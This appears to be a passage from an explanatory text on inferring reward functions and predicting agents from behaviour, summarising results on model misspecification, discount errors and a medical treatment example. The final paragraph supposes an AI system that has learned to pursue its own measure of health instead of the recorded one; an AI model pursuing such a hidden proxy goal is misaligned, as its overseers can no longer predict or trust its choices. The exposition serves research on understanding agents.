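The observer can't learn the model from the same behaviour alone. Suppose a person always takes the short route across the grass. They may plan well and not mind grass, or they may hate grass and plan so badly that they always choose what is worst for them. They may also have no preference and follow a fixed habit. All three explanations predict the same trips. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that preferring the simplest combination of a reward function and a planning method doesn't solve this problem. As Skalse and Abate summarize the result, some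 degenerate explanations always remain.

An observer therefore has to assume some model, and Skalse and Abate work out exactly how wrong that model can be, which depends on what the observer wants to recover.

| Assumed model | Errors that still allow the observer to find the best policies | Errors that still allow the observer to rank all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect planner | None | None; even the correct model is not enough, except in trivial cases |
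| Boltzmann-rational agent | Any, if the agent takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy agent | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on unpredictability |

An observer who wants only the best policies for the same environment can tolerate errors in the Boltzmann model. Suppose g is really 0 and a person takes the better route 60% of the time, however much better it is. An observer who assumes β = 1 infers that the short route is better by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, which implies that g is 2.8. That is far too high, but it still makes the short route best. Once the new gate opens, though, the observer would go through it at a cost of 6, when the short route really costs 4.

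A wrong β is harmless if the observer is free to adjust every cost, because it then multiplies every inferred reward by the same number. Suppose all three routes are open, dirt costs 1, grass costs 2, and the agent's β is 2. An observer who assumes that β is 1 infers costs of 2 and 4, which rank the routes in the same way. An observer who watched choices between the short and long routes, but fixed the cost of dirt at 1, would infer that grass also costs 1.

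Errors about the discount or the effects of actions are much more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that even an arbitrarily small error in either can lead an observer to infer a reward function whose STARC distance from the true one is at least 0.5, out of a maximum of 1. Suppose the third reward function in the depot example is the true one and the robot discounts at 0.89, so it goes straight to the office. An observer who assumes 0.9 calculates that this reward function would send the robot to the station, and so rules out the true reward function. This matters when inferring people's reward functions, because researchers' estimates of how much people discount the future vary widely.

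Skalse and Abate also prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred reward. On the two-route map with β = 1, an agent takes the short route 50.25% of the time if it is better by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if it is worse by 0.01. An observer would need well over 100,000 trips to tell the two apart reliably, but a planner that confused them would lose only 0.01 in reward per trip. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because STARC distances ignore how large the difference in reward is and so count the two reward functions as opposites.

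Experiments also suggest that the observer's model of the agent matters more than how rational the agent is. *Human Irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) tested reward inference on simulated people with different biases. A wrong model of the bias could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the model improved. When the model was correct, a biased person's behaviour could reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational person's, as the Boltzmann agent's does on the two-route map.

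### Predicting an agent in a new setting

An observer may want to predict what an agent will do next more than to learn its reward function. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, calculate how far past behaviour determines an agent's decisions in a new setting. Unlike the observers above, theirs also sees how much utility each outcome brought, but it can't see the agent's model of the world. Bellot and colleagues assume that the agent chooses whatever its model predicts is best, and that the model correctly predicts the effects of every decision in the original setting.

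One of their examples is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the original setting, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. All of these patients recover on B and half of them on A. Among the other 60%, a third recover whichever treatment they get. Overall, B works for 60% of patients and A for 40%, so the system prescribes B.

Now suppose doctors want to use the system for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The drug changes nothing for the 40% who would have had good blood pressure anyway. All of this group recover on B and only half on A, which adds 20 percentage points to B's advantage across all patients. For the other 60%, there are no data on how either treatment works with good blood pressure. The system's model might predict that all of them would recover on B and none on A, or the reverse. B's predicted advantage could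 therefore be as high as 20 + 60 = 80 points or as low as 20 − 60 = −40 points.

The range includes zero, so the observer can't tell which treatment the system will choose. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the original data perfectly. In one, B works for 80% of patients on the new drug and A for 20%. In the other, B works for 40% and A for 80%.

In a case like this, the observer can rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's known advantage is larger than the share of patients without relevant data. If 90% of patients had already had good blood pressure and B's advantage among them was still worth 20 points overall, B's predicted advantage would be at least 10 points, and the observer could rule out A. Watching the system in more settings can also narrow the range. But if the observer knows only that something about patients' blood pressure will change, past behaviour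 can't rule out any decision.

Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions to let the system's model of the original setting be slightly wrong, by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. B's predicted advantage could then lie anywhere from about −55 to 88 points.

The system may also have learned to pursue its own measure of health instead of the recorded one, much as the mouse learned to head for the corner instead of the cheese. Suppose that when the record shows a recovery, the system's own measure also shows one at least 90% of the time. B's predicted advantage then ranges from −64 to 82 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the range is −100 to 100, and the system's past choices don't help the observer predict which treatment it will prescribe.
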